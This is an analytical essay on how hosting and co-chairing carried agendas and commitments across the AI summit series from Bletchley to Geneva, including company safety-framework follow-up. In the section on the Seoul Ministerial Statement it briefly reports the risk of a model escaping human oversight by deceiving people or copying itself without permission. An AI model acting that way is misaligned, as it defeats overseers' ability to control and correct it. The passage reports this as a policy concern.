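# Shared hosts between successive AI summits: what co-hosting and co-chairing carried forward

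## What a summit host controls, and what a shared host could pass on

At the international AI summits, heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The early summits focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since. Switzerland plans to hold the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028.

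The summit series is not based on a treaty and has no secretariat, the standing office that in many international bodies keeps records, prepares meetings and checks whether governments did what they promised. Each new host therefore depends on what earlier organisers hand over. For some pairs of successive summits, one country had a formal role in both. Such a shared host might carry agendas and commitments forward, or it might just make it easier for the next host to start on its own agenda.

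| Place and date | Title | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Next host named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | None | South Korea, then France |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea | United Kingdom (co-host and co-chair) | France (already named at Bletchley) |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France | India (co-chair) | India |
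| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India | Apparently none | Switzerland |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | AI Summit | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates (co-chair) | United Arab Emirates (2028) |

A co-host helps organise a summit, while a co-chair helps lead its sessions and may have had no part in organising it. The United Kingdom was both at Seoul. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session, according to the UK government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The two countries' technology ministries ran the ministers' meeting together, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

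So far, every second handover between summits has had a shared host. The United Kingdom links Bletchley to Seoul, India links Paris to New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates should link Geneva to its own summit. Seoul and Paris had no host in common, since South Korea and the United Kingdom ran Seoul, while France and India led Paris. France signed the Seoul Declaration but did not help run the meeting. New Delhi and Geneva also seem to have no shared host, since Switzerland does not appear to have co-hosted or co-chaired the Indian summit and India has no announced role in leading the Swiss one.

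### What the host decides

The host of each summit draws up the guest list, with no membership rule to follow. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), counts 28 participants that the British government invited to the first day at Bletchley: 27 countries and the European Union. The guest list for Seoul had the same 28. The French government expected more than 90 countries in Paris.

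The host also chooses the themes, which have varied widely. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* associates Bletchley with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with economic and societal impact, and New Delhi with development and inclusion. The French organisers set up five tracks for Paris, including one on the future of work and one on innovation and culture, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The host's control also extends to the months before a summit. India's IT ministry made a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi an official pre-summit event, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025).

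Drafting is harder to see from outside. The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day with the support of all 28 participants, so negotiators must have settled most of the wording before the summit began. A host also largely decides who can sign what by deciding who sits in which session. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on safety testing. At Seoul, too, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, while ministers from the larger group issued their own text.

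Finally, the host controls the summit's announcements, including the name of the next host. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology minister, said in her opening remarks at Bletchley that South Korea would host in six months and France in a year, as The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023) reported. No vote or fixed rotation determines the next host. Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* noted that there were still no public plans for anything after it.

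There is a case for leaving all this with the host. Velasco and colleagues credit the loose arrangement with winning high-level political commitment, because a head of government who can shape a summit has a reason to spend effort on it. They drew on a workshop with representatives of earlier summits' organisers, so they are well informed about how hosts work, but perhaps generous about how well the first two summits went.

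### The work that no office does

The full set of summit commitments is spread across several national archives, each controlled by its own government. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, but the texts first appeared on the British government's website, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) was copied from there. The British page for one of the annexes now carries a notice that it dates from the Sunak government.

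Follow-up depends on the next host's programme. The Seoul organisers planned to ask "a limited number of participants" to report on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments. This follow-up consisted of companies and governments describing their own conduct, and it happened only because the organisers made room for it. Preparation between meetings, the third job, passes to a new group of officials each time. Velasco and colleagues write that such light coordination usually leads to irregular records, uneven quality and lost knowledge. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a July update of the memo, still found host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

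Governments could have set up an office but have not. The political scientists Vabulas and Snidal studied this choice in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020). They define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a group of three or more states that take part at a high level, state shared expectations without a treaty, and meet repeatedly without a secretariat or headquarters. They found 149 such bodies, from the Concert of Europe in 1815 to the G20. States use them heavily for sensitive subjects. Security is the central concern of 32 percent of the informal bodies, compared with 4 percent of the formal ones.

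Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal bodies partly to protect their autonomy, since there is no staff to develop aims of its own. Informal bodies also keep discussions confidential, cost little, and can be changed quickly by their members. The data show where informal bodies are common, but the motives are the researchers' interpretation. Roger (2016) offers a rival explanation in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*. He argues that a government may favour informality because domestic constraints rule out a formal organisation, or because its negotiators want to keep their independence. States may also disagree about how formal a body should be, in which case the more powerful ones get their way. If Vabulas and Snidal are right, most participants in the AI summits are content without a secretariat, whereas on Roger's account some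 may want one but lack the power to get it.

The AI summits fit the definition loosely, because the host decides who attends and attendance has ranged from 28 to over 90, so participants are more like guests than members. One finding about informal bodies still applies to the summits, which is that such bodies usually last a long time without becoming formal, and many manage by having the chairing country act as a temporary secretariat, as the G20 does. When successive AI summits share a host, one part of this temporary secretariat in effect stays on after the chair changes.

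### Why a chair has its own uses for the job

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg explains what a government gains from running a negotiation, and why other governments let it do so even though they guard their independence. He argues that talks among many parties break down in three ways. The agenda becomes overcrowded or unstable, the parties miss a possible agreement because each hides what it would really accept, or the group has nobody to speak for it to outsiders. Governments therefore give the chair three jobs, which Tallberg calls agenda management, brokerage and representation.

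At an AI summit, the first two correspond to choosing the themes and preparing the declaration. Representation fits the host's dealings with AI companies, whose promises on frontier AI were the main result of the Seoul summit.

These jobs give the chair two advantages. It is better informed, because governments tell it in private where their limits lie and it comes to know the subject and the procedure better than others do. It also controls procedure, including the order of business, the format, who speaks, and whether everyone works from a single draft. Tallberg expects the chair to use these advantages to help the parties reach an agreement that makes them better off, and to steer them towards whichever mutually acceptable agreement is closest to its own position.

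How far a host can steer a summit depends on the rules. Tallberg expects a chair to have little room to steer when every party must consent. AI summit texts need consent too, but a government that dislikes a text can leave it unsigned, so a host can accept fewer signatures to keep the content it wants. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs in multilateral negotiations, likewise found that a chair's influence depends on political support, the scope of the mandate and the decision rules. An AI summit host has no written mandate, so it is free to improvise but has little formal authority.

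Tallberg also describes a competing view, in which chairs try to be neutral because others expect it. The changes of theme from host to host count against a strong form of that view. They support Tallberg's own theory less than they seem to, because participants accept that a host picks the themes, so hard bargaining isn't needed to explain the changes. His tests also come mainly from the European Union, where member governments take turns in the chair under detailed rules and with a permanent staff. Tallberg (2009) reports firm support for the theory there, but raises the objection that the EU may be unique.

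He expects governments to give each other latitude when the chair rotates, because each will have its turn, and he names discontinuity as the main risk. He also mentions co-chairs as a safeguard, since two chairs have reason to monitor each other.

### Two ways to overlap

In one design the outgoing host stays on, as the United Kingdom did at Seoul. It has the drafts and contact lists, and it knows which government objected to which phrase. It also has a motive to use them, because it negotiated and announced the existing commitments. Most important, it has a formal position while the new text is being written, so it can object if the new host drops something. This design should therefore do well at following up earlier promises. The drawback is that the hosts must coordinate, and Velasco and colleagues warn of deadlock when co-hosts disagree. The new host can still act alone in some ways,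 as South Korea's foreign ministry did when it ran its own AI Global Forum at the same location on the second day of the Seoul summit.

In the other design, the incoming host is brought in early, as India was at Paris and the United Arab Emirates will be at Geneva. It learns how a summit works, hears the objections at first hand, and gets a chance to place its own themes in the text a year ahead. It can then use what it learned when it runs the following summit. But by that time the previous host has left the chair, and nobody else with a formal role has a stake in the older promises. The new host knows what they were but is free to ignore them. Tallberg's point about latitude also suggests that a co-chair expecting its own turn soon has little reason to press the current chair hard.

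One could argue instead that a country that co-chairs a summit puts its name to the result, so it abandons its own commitments if it lets them lapse as host of a later summit. By that argument, India should have felt bound by the outcome of the Paris summit, which it co-chaired. The two designs differ mainly on how much co-chairing binds a government, and theory does not settle that.

### Four tests of what a handover carries

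The test for whether themes were kept compares the official priorities of one summit with those of the next. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists three priorities for Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Safety came from Bletchley, and the other two were added. This is the easiest test to pass, because words like "trust" and "safety" are broad enough to cover almost any programme.

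One test is whether the next host followed up on dated commitments, since a deadline makes a lapse visible. At Seoul, companies agreed to present frameworks for managing the risks of their models in time for the Paris summit. Researchers can therefore check whether the companies did so, whether the French hosts asked, and whether anyone judged the contents. Of the four tests, this one gives the best evidence of whether a handover worked, but it applies only to commitments with a written deadline.

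*Earlier texts cited or reviewed.* In the Seoul Declaration, leaders wrote that they were building on the work at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they acknowledged the Bletchley statement on safety testing by name. Such citations take little effort, and Donelan's talk of a "Bletchley Effect" at the close of Seoul, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, took even less. A review that compares what governments promised with what they did is much stronger evidence of continuity.

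One test of what a shared host passed on is whether it kept the same officials or staff. Most of the knowledge of a negotiation is held by the people who conducted it, including the sherpas, the officials who prepare a summit for a head of government. Before the Seoul summit, the British government appointed Imran Shafi, its director of AI policy, to work on it, according to its announcement *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Governments rarely publish who drafted what, so finding no retained staff may only mean that the names are not public.

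A handover can pass these tests for reasons unrelated to a shared host. Every later host, from South Korea to the United Arab Emirates, was among the 28 participants at Bletchley, so each had some direct experience of the series before hosting. France had fifteen months' notice that it would host. The intervals between summits have also grown, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to about sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The handover to Seoul, the only one in which the outgoing host stayed on, was also the quickest and kept the same guest list, so continuity there would have been likely even if the United Kingdom had not co-hosted.

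## Bletchley to Seoul: the United Kingdom stays on as co-host

At Bletchley, South Korea agreed to "co-host a mini virtual summit on AI in the next 6 months", and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Britain therefore expected South Korea to share the hosting from the outset, at a smaller meeting before the French summit, but it did not name Korea's partner. A Korean spokesperson said that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, was delighted that Korea would co-host the mini summit, and the French presidency said it would be happy to host the next one in person.

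Some reports simplified this. The Reuters dispatch in The Korea Times mentioned neither a partner for South Korea nor the small scale of its summit, but the newspaper's own article, *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023), kept the official description. The wording matters because a government that agrees to co-host a small follow-up has a weaker claim to set the agenda alone than one that takes over a full summit.

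The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the text that the countries agreed, does not name the next host and says only that they look forward to meeting again in 2024. The UK government named the hosts in its press release and again in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which reports that participants "welcomed news" of the two offers. There is no sign that the participants chose the hosts, though they may have been content with the choice.

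Britain also used the Chair's Summary to pass work on to later hosts, in a list that is the closest thing to a written handover between Bletchley and Seoul. The list contains eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had raised and agreed to take up again at the Korean and French summits. One was to put the companies' voluntary promises on a legal footing, and another was to presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe.

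### Two days in Seoul

By April 2024, the leaders still planned to meet online, but the ministers would now meet in person in Seoul the next day, and the summit's title no longer included the word "safety". In the UK government's announcement that month, Lee said that Korea "takes the baton from the UK", while the British side promised to continue the legacy of Bletchley. The British government appointed Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, and Imran Shafi to lead its preparations.

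Yoon and Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session on the evening of 21 May, from 8:30 to 10:12. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* lists nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations, the OECD and representatives of AI developers. Japan's prime minister took part by video message, and Australia joined only the final text. Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, reported that the organisers had not invited China to this session, though a Chinese official was to attend the ministers' meeting.

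Lee and Michelle Donelan co-chaired that meeting the next afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. In the part on safety, the national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, were to present their work, and ministers were to discuss the interim version of the scientific report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. The other part covered "sustainability and resilience", which the organisers took to include energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. Korean officials were particularly interested in energy. Song Sang-hoon, a director general at the Korean science ministry, said beforehand that Korea would build "a new global agenda" around its own plans for AI and semiconductors, including low-power chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government: "Safety, Innovation, and Inclusion Spirit Presented at AI Seoul Summit"*.

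South Korea's own AI Global Forum ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. that day, overlapping the entire ministers' session. A high-level roundtable filled the morning, and the public could watch the afternoon's expert sessions on YouTube. CSIS noted that the two events had mostly the same participants.

The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, thanked Donelan and the British delegation as co-hosts of the summit when he opened the forum. But Cho (2024) said in *Opening Remarks* that the forum itself was meant to advance the vision of global rules on digital ethics and AI that President Yoon had set out in Paris in June 2023, five months before Bletchley. He described Korea as well placed to help "shape the rules of the road" because it makes both AI software and hardware.

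### Five texts, and whose priorities they served

The summit and the forum produced five texts. Neither government has published drafts, so any judgement about what each wanted has to rest on what it asked for beforehand and what it claimed afterwards.

The main idea of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' general statement, came from Korea. In it, ten countries and the EU agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" that belong together in international discussions. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, told the leaders that he was hosting them to widen the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. He also reminded them of the Digital Bill of Rights, which his government had issued in September 2023 with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Korea had therefore adopted two of the three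 Seoul goals, safety and innovation, as principles before the first summit met.

The declaration has British elements too, such as support for safety institutes. Other parts served neither co-host. The leaders promised to keep supporting the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a set of voluntary rules for AI developers that the G7 launched under Japan's presidency, and welcomed a group of countries that Japan had formed around the process.

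The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the declaration, covers cooperation between safety institutes and comes closest to a purely British text. Britain had launched its own institute at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Sunak said that numerous countries had followed suit and that he was delighted to have agreement on a network. The leaders had been more cautious, writing of a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners". Korea also gained something. Yoon told the session that his country would set up its own institute as a node of the network, so the British may not have had to push the text past a reluctant partner.

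The Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU agreed, reflects the priorities of both co-hosts, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The safety paragraphs are the most specific that governments had agreed at either summit. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

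Here too the UK government's press release was stronger than the text. It described countries as agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, whereas the ministers had written of an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration". The innovation paragraphs match Korean interests more closely, with support for small firms, AI in manufacturing and logistics, and low-power chips. The two ministers' closing remarks show the same split. Donelan called the agreements the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda". Lee also spoke of the safety institutes, but in the same sentence promised to share successful cases of low-power chips.

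### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, and both governments announced them. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the only obligation with a date was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit.

The rest sets out what such a framework should cover. A company has to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It has to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk it would regard as intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check how close its models are to them. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also has to describe the safeguards that would keep risk below each threshold and the steps it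 would take if a model reached one. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also agreed to assign responsibility and resources for this work internally, to report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and to explain what part governments, academics and the public had in judging it.

These promises give the companies wide discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The signatories appointed no outside body to judge whether a framework was good enough. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024),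 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading the scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

In substance, the Seoul commitments were a continuation of Bletchley. The signatories included all seven developers that had published safety policies just before the Bletchley summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among the nine others were the Korean firms Naver and Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Korea's part in recruiting them is hard to judge. The British release credits both governments, and Lee described the commitments as the companies' work in collaboration with both governments. More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the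 UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul AI Business Pledge was Korea's own initiative, which Lee announced at the AI Global Forum with company representatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists fourteen original signatories, six of them Korean, and Cisco joined in August 2024. Eight of the fourteen, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before.

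In the pledge, the companies promised to manage risks internally and cooperate with safety institutes. They also promised to work with small firms and start-ups, bring AI into traditional industries, offer internships and training, and launch services for socially vulnerable people. They set no deadline or thresholds, and they did not promise to hold back a dangerous model. They cited the Hiroshima code, a UN resolution and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but not Bletchley.

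The pledge gives a rough idea of what Korea would have asked of companies without a British co-host, and it suggests that Britain cared more than Korea about thresholds and a publication date. The comparison is imperfect because the pledge refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and therefore did not need to repeat their promises on severe risk.

### The Bletchley and Seoul texts compared

In *AI Seoul Summit: 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* (2024), Computer Weekly judged that the Seoul Declaration mostly repeated what governments had agreed at Bletchley, with some additions. That seems right for the leaders' declaration, but it is less true of the Ministerial Statement, which a larger group agreed a day later. The table compares the Bletchley Declaration with all three government texts from Seoul, which the Australian Government has published together.

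| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul texts, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe" risks; no use of "catastrophic" |
| Main dangers at the frontier | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight |
| Limits on risk | None; national policies based on risk | Thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for before the French summit |
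| Developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A "particular responsibility" |
| Safety research | An "internationally inclusive network" | A network of institutes among "key partners" |
| Innovation | A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | One of three main goals; support for small firms, protection of intellectual property, use in public services and industry |
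| Inclusivity | Bridging the digital divide, help for developing countries | One of three main goals; adds digital skills, linguistic and cultural diversity, vulnerable groups |
| AI's own energy use | Absent | Environmental footprint, low-power chips |
| Political values | Human rights | Adds democratic values and the rule of law, in the leaders' text only |

On safety, the governments became more precise and somewhat less alarmed. They moved from a broad warning about catastrophe to naming two kinds of dangerous capability and planning to define limits. Neither disinformation nor cybersecurity, which the Bletchley signatories had singled out as a special concern, appears as a danger in the Seoul government texts. It is unclear whether anyone decided to drop them or whether ministers concentrated on the capabilities they could most easily agree to call severe.

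The Bletchley Declaration had already covered innovation and inclusivity, and a good part of it is about inclusivity. At Seoul, countries raised the two from supporting clauses to main goals. The newest material is on energy, small firms and intellectual property.

Some of the differences come from who was signing. Leaders of a small group, mostly G7 members, could write about protecting "democratic values", while ministers from the larger group left the phrase out. The larger group had also changed a little since Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been there, signed the Ministerial Statement, while Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign at Seoul. CSIS described the invitation list as the same, perhaps loosely. The British government said that China took part in the ministers' discussions in person.

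Two of the eight policies that Britain had listed for its successors clearly influenced the Seoul summit. The companies' thresholds reflect the idea that a model should pass certain "gates" before release, though the developer itself now decides whether its model has passed. Equity, the last item on the list, became the inclusivity goal. Ministers also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models, but did not go as far as the suggestion that governments should test models early in training.

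The government texts also contain nothing about election interference, the risks and benefits of open-source models, or standards for how often a model may fail. Most significantly, participants at Bletchley had suggested eventually turning voluntary promises into law, but the main result of Seoul was more voluntary promises. Ministers may have discussed all of this in Seoul without agreeing on anything to write down.

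### Reporting back on Bletchley

The organisers sought updates on the Bletchley commitments mainly from the companies. In a joint article before the summit, Yoon and Sunak wrote that they would ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk", according to LatestLY's *Global AI Summit 2024* (2024). CSIS reported that a select group of industry representatives then presented their safety measures to the leaders.

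A serious review seems unlikely, because the participants had 102 minutes to cover three themes as well as the company reports. The two governments left the companies' answers out of the agreed texts and the British press releases on the outcomes, so outsiders cannot compare what a company promised with what it reported doing.

Companies at Bletchley had agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the British institute access to their models before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Computer Weekly did not report whether those three had released a new model in the meantime, and a developer with nothing new to release would not have broken its promise. When Computer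 Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this problem, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Britain was well placed to press the point, because its own institute was the one waiting for access and its prime minister was co-chairing the session. It may have done so privately, but its ministers talked publicly about the new commitments rather than the old ones.

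### Did Britain keep safety on the agenda, or had Korea already widened it?

Observers disagreed about the Seoul summit. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) credits it with giving momentum to the safety work begun at Bletchley. Whitfield's *The AI Safety Summit process* (2024) calls it a "muted follow-up" and discusses it under a heading about a shift away from safety. CSIS concluded that the summit had kept up momentum, but saw some merit in the complaint that new topics had diluted what made Bletchley distinctive.

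The case for British influence rests on the detail of the Seoul texts. Almost everything precise in them concerned safety: the two dangerous capabilities, the thresholds, the companies' frameworks and the cooperation between institutes. The threshold proposals and company frameworks also had a date attached. Britain had promoted earlier forms of this work at Bletchley, and as co-host at Seoul it could defend the work while the new texts were being negotiated.

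Korea showed early on that it wanted an agenda broader than safety, and having the United Kingdom as co-host did not prevent that change. On the first day at Bletchley, Lee said that governments should secure AI's safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology". The joint announcement in April 2024 included innovation and inclusivity. The day before the Seoul summit, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Yoon's office, told reporters that Bletchley had focused on safety and that Seoul would widen the agenda to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks.

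There is little evidence that Britain tried to prevent it. The British government presented the three priorities as its own, and in the April announcement it described innovation as a particular focus of its approach to AI. Participants at Bletchley had asked for more attention to developing countries and to the equitable sharing of benefits. Korea also wanted some of what Britain wanted, including a safety institute. The two governments seem to have accommodated each other fairly easily, and having several texts helped because neither had to fit all its priorities into one.

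Both readings are therefore partly right. Britain's presence probably explains why the work on safety continued in such detail, though the short interval between the two summits may have helped. Even with Britain as co-host, safety was not the only main subject at Seoul.

### How the handover does on the four tests

Safety carried over from Bletchley to Seoul as a declared priority and was the subject of the most detailed commitments, although the Seoul summit also had two new goals.

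It does less well on follow-up, partly because the Bletchley participants had set few dates. They met again in 2024, and the interim scientific report was ready for the summit. The promise on model testing was tied to the companies' next model versions instead of a calendar date, and the only visible check on it was the companies' own account.

The Seoul texts, including the ministers' statement, often cite Bletchley, but none contains a review of what governments or companies had done since. Britain's list of eight policies would have been an obvious basis for one, but the co-hosts published no account of progress on it.

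The two leaders and two ministers who chaired the Seoul summit had all taken part in Bletchley, so very little could have been lost through forgetting. Sunak had hosted the leaders at Bletchley, and Yoon had joined their session online. Donelan had opened the summit, and Lee had attended as Korea's minister. The British government did not state whether Shafi and de Zoete had also prepared Bletchley, but both held senior posts in AI policy and could draw on colleagues who had.

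Nearly all the deadlines in the new commitments were tied to the next summit, in France, which neither Britain nor South Korea would chair. The companies' frameworks, the governments' proposals on thresholds and the final scientific report were all due by then.

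## Seoul to Paris: a handover without a shared host

France had longer to prepare than any previous host because the British government had named it fifteen months ahead. In March 2024, President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of organising the Paris summit, according to the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). Bouverot, an engineer and business executive, had just co-chaired the commission that advised the French government on AI. She took up the job two months before the Seoul summit, so her team could follow that meeting knowing that they would be responsible for the deadlines it set.

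The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* credits the United Kingdom and South Korea with the "momentum" on which France was building, but India was France's only co-chair. A steering committee of about 40 countries and international institutions met five times to set the general direction of the preparations. Britain and South Korea may well have sat on it, although the press kit does not list the members. Membership would in any case have given them much less influence than co-chairing.

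The clearest British contribution came from the AI safety institute in London. In November 2024, in the lead-up to the Paris summit, it held a conference with GovAI on the companies' Seoul commitments. According to GovAI, companies gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks at the conference. A British public body was still following up the main result of Seoul, but at one of about a hundred side events around the world. There is no sign of a similar Korean contribution.

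### What France changed

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley and the AI Seoul Summit, France called its summit the AI Action Summit. In the press kit, Bouverot described the change of approach as "a shift from science fiction to reality".

She was franker about France's own interest when she spoke to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee five days before the summit. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she said that the organisers wanted to make the subject concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and that they also had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She presented open-source models and French talent as the answer to the American and Chinese lead. The press kit has the same emphasis. It describes the summit's aims after four pages on French AI, one of them about cheap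 low-carbon electricity for data centres.

The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page lists three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. Working groups had been meeting on five themes since the summer of 2024, each under an envoy France had appointed. The press kit lists the groups' sizes and intended outputs.

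| Theme | Who took part | Planned results |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | More than 200 people | A global platform and incubator for open data, models and tools |
| Future of work | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions and researchers | A network of observatories to measure AI's effect on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries | AI in more languages and sectors, respect for copyright |
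| Trust in AI | More than 20 states, about 50 civil society groups, about 30 companies | Common standards, open technical tools, a review of companies' safety commitments |
| Global governance of AI | About 70 partners | A map of existing governance and its gaps |

The guest list grew even more than the agenda. The French expected almost 100 countries, against 28 participants at Seoul, and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society for events from 6 to 11 February 2025. They justified the expansion by saying that existing forums were narrow, with only seven countries taking part in all the main international initiatives on AI and 119 taking part in none.

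Inviting widely made agreement much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. It also had a diplomatic reason for inviting widely. China had not signed the texts at Seoul, and Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in May 2024 that confirmed China's participation in Paris. Bouverot went to Beijing in November to prepare for it.

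### Which companies met the deadline

According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, a civil society tracker found that six of the sixteen companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul had fully met the commitments by the deadline of 10 February 2025, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The commitments were loosely worded, so judging compliance takes some discretion, and the line between "fully" and "partly" is less certain than the number of companies that published something.

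That number can be checked against a list of published frameworks kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The list covers the original sixteen signatories and four that joined later (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia). An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven frameworks, ten of them from original signatories, which agrees with the tracker.

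Four of the original signatories had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI. METR put IBM and Samsung in a separate category because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, is the most telling case. The summit's organisers listed it in their press kit among the world's "top champions". If the French government had cared much about the Seoul deadline, it could have pressed Mistral more easily than any other company. The December 2025 copy of the METR list still had Mistral among the companies without a framework.

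Nvidia published its framework soon after the summit, bringing the total to twelve by March 2025, where it remained nine months later. Some companies had published in the last days before the deadline, so it seems to have had some effect, but publication nearly stopped after the summit.

The frameworks' contents also fall short in places. METR compared the twelve frameworks in March 2025, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and again in December. The table shows how many included some of the elements that matter most for the Seoul promises.

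| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Thresholds were the main thing the companies had agreed to put in their frameworks, but METR found none in three of the twelve (Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's). Cohere's framework focuses more on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code, than on catastrophic risks. All the companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, but at the end of 2025 a third of them still had no conditions for halting development. METR records only whether an element is present,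 so its count is not a good measure of how strict the frameworks are.

By then legislators had begun to take over the job. METR's December edition covers the companies' frameworks alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. California has thus done roughly what participants at Bletchley suggested, but outside the summit series.

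The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and three more versions by May, according to METR's *Published company policies*, which now lists version 3.4. The Seoul commitments allow such revisions, but nobody outside the company has the job of judging them.

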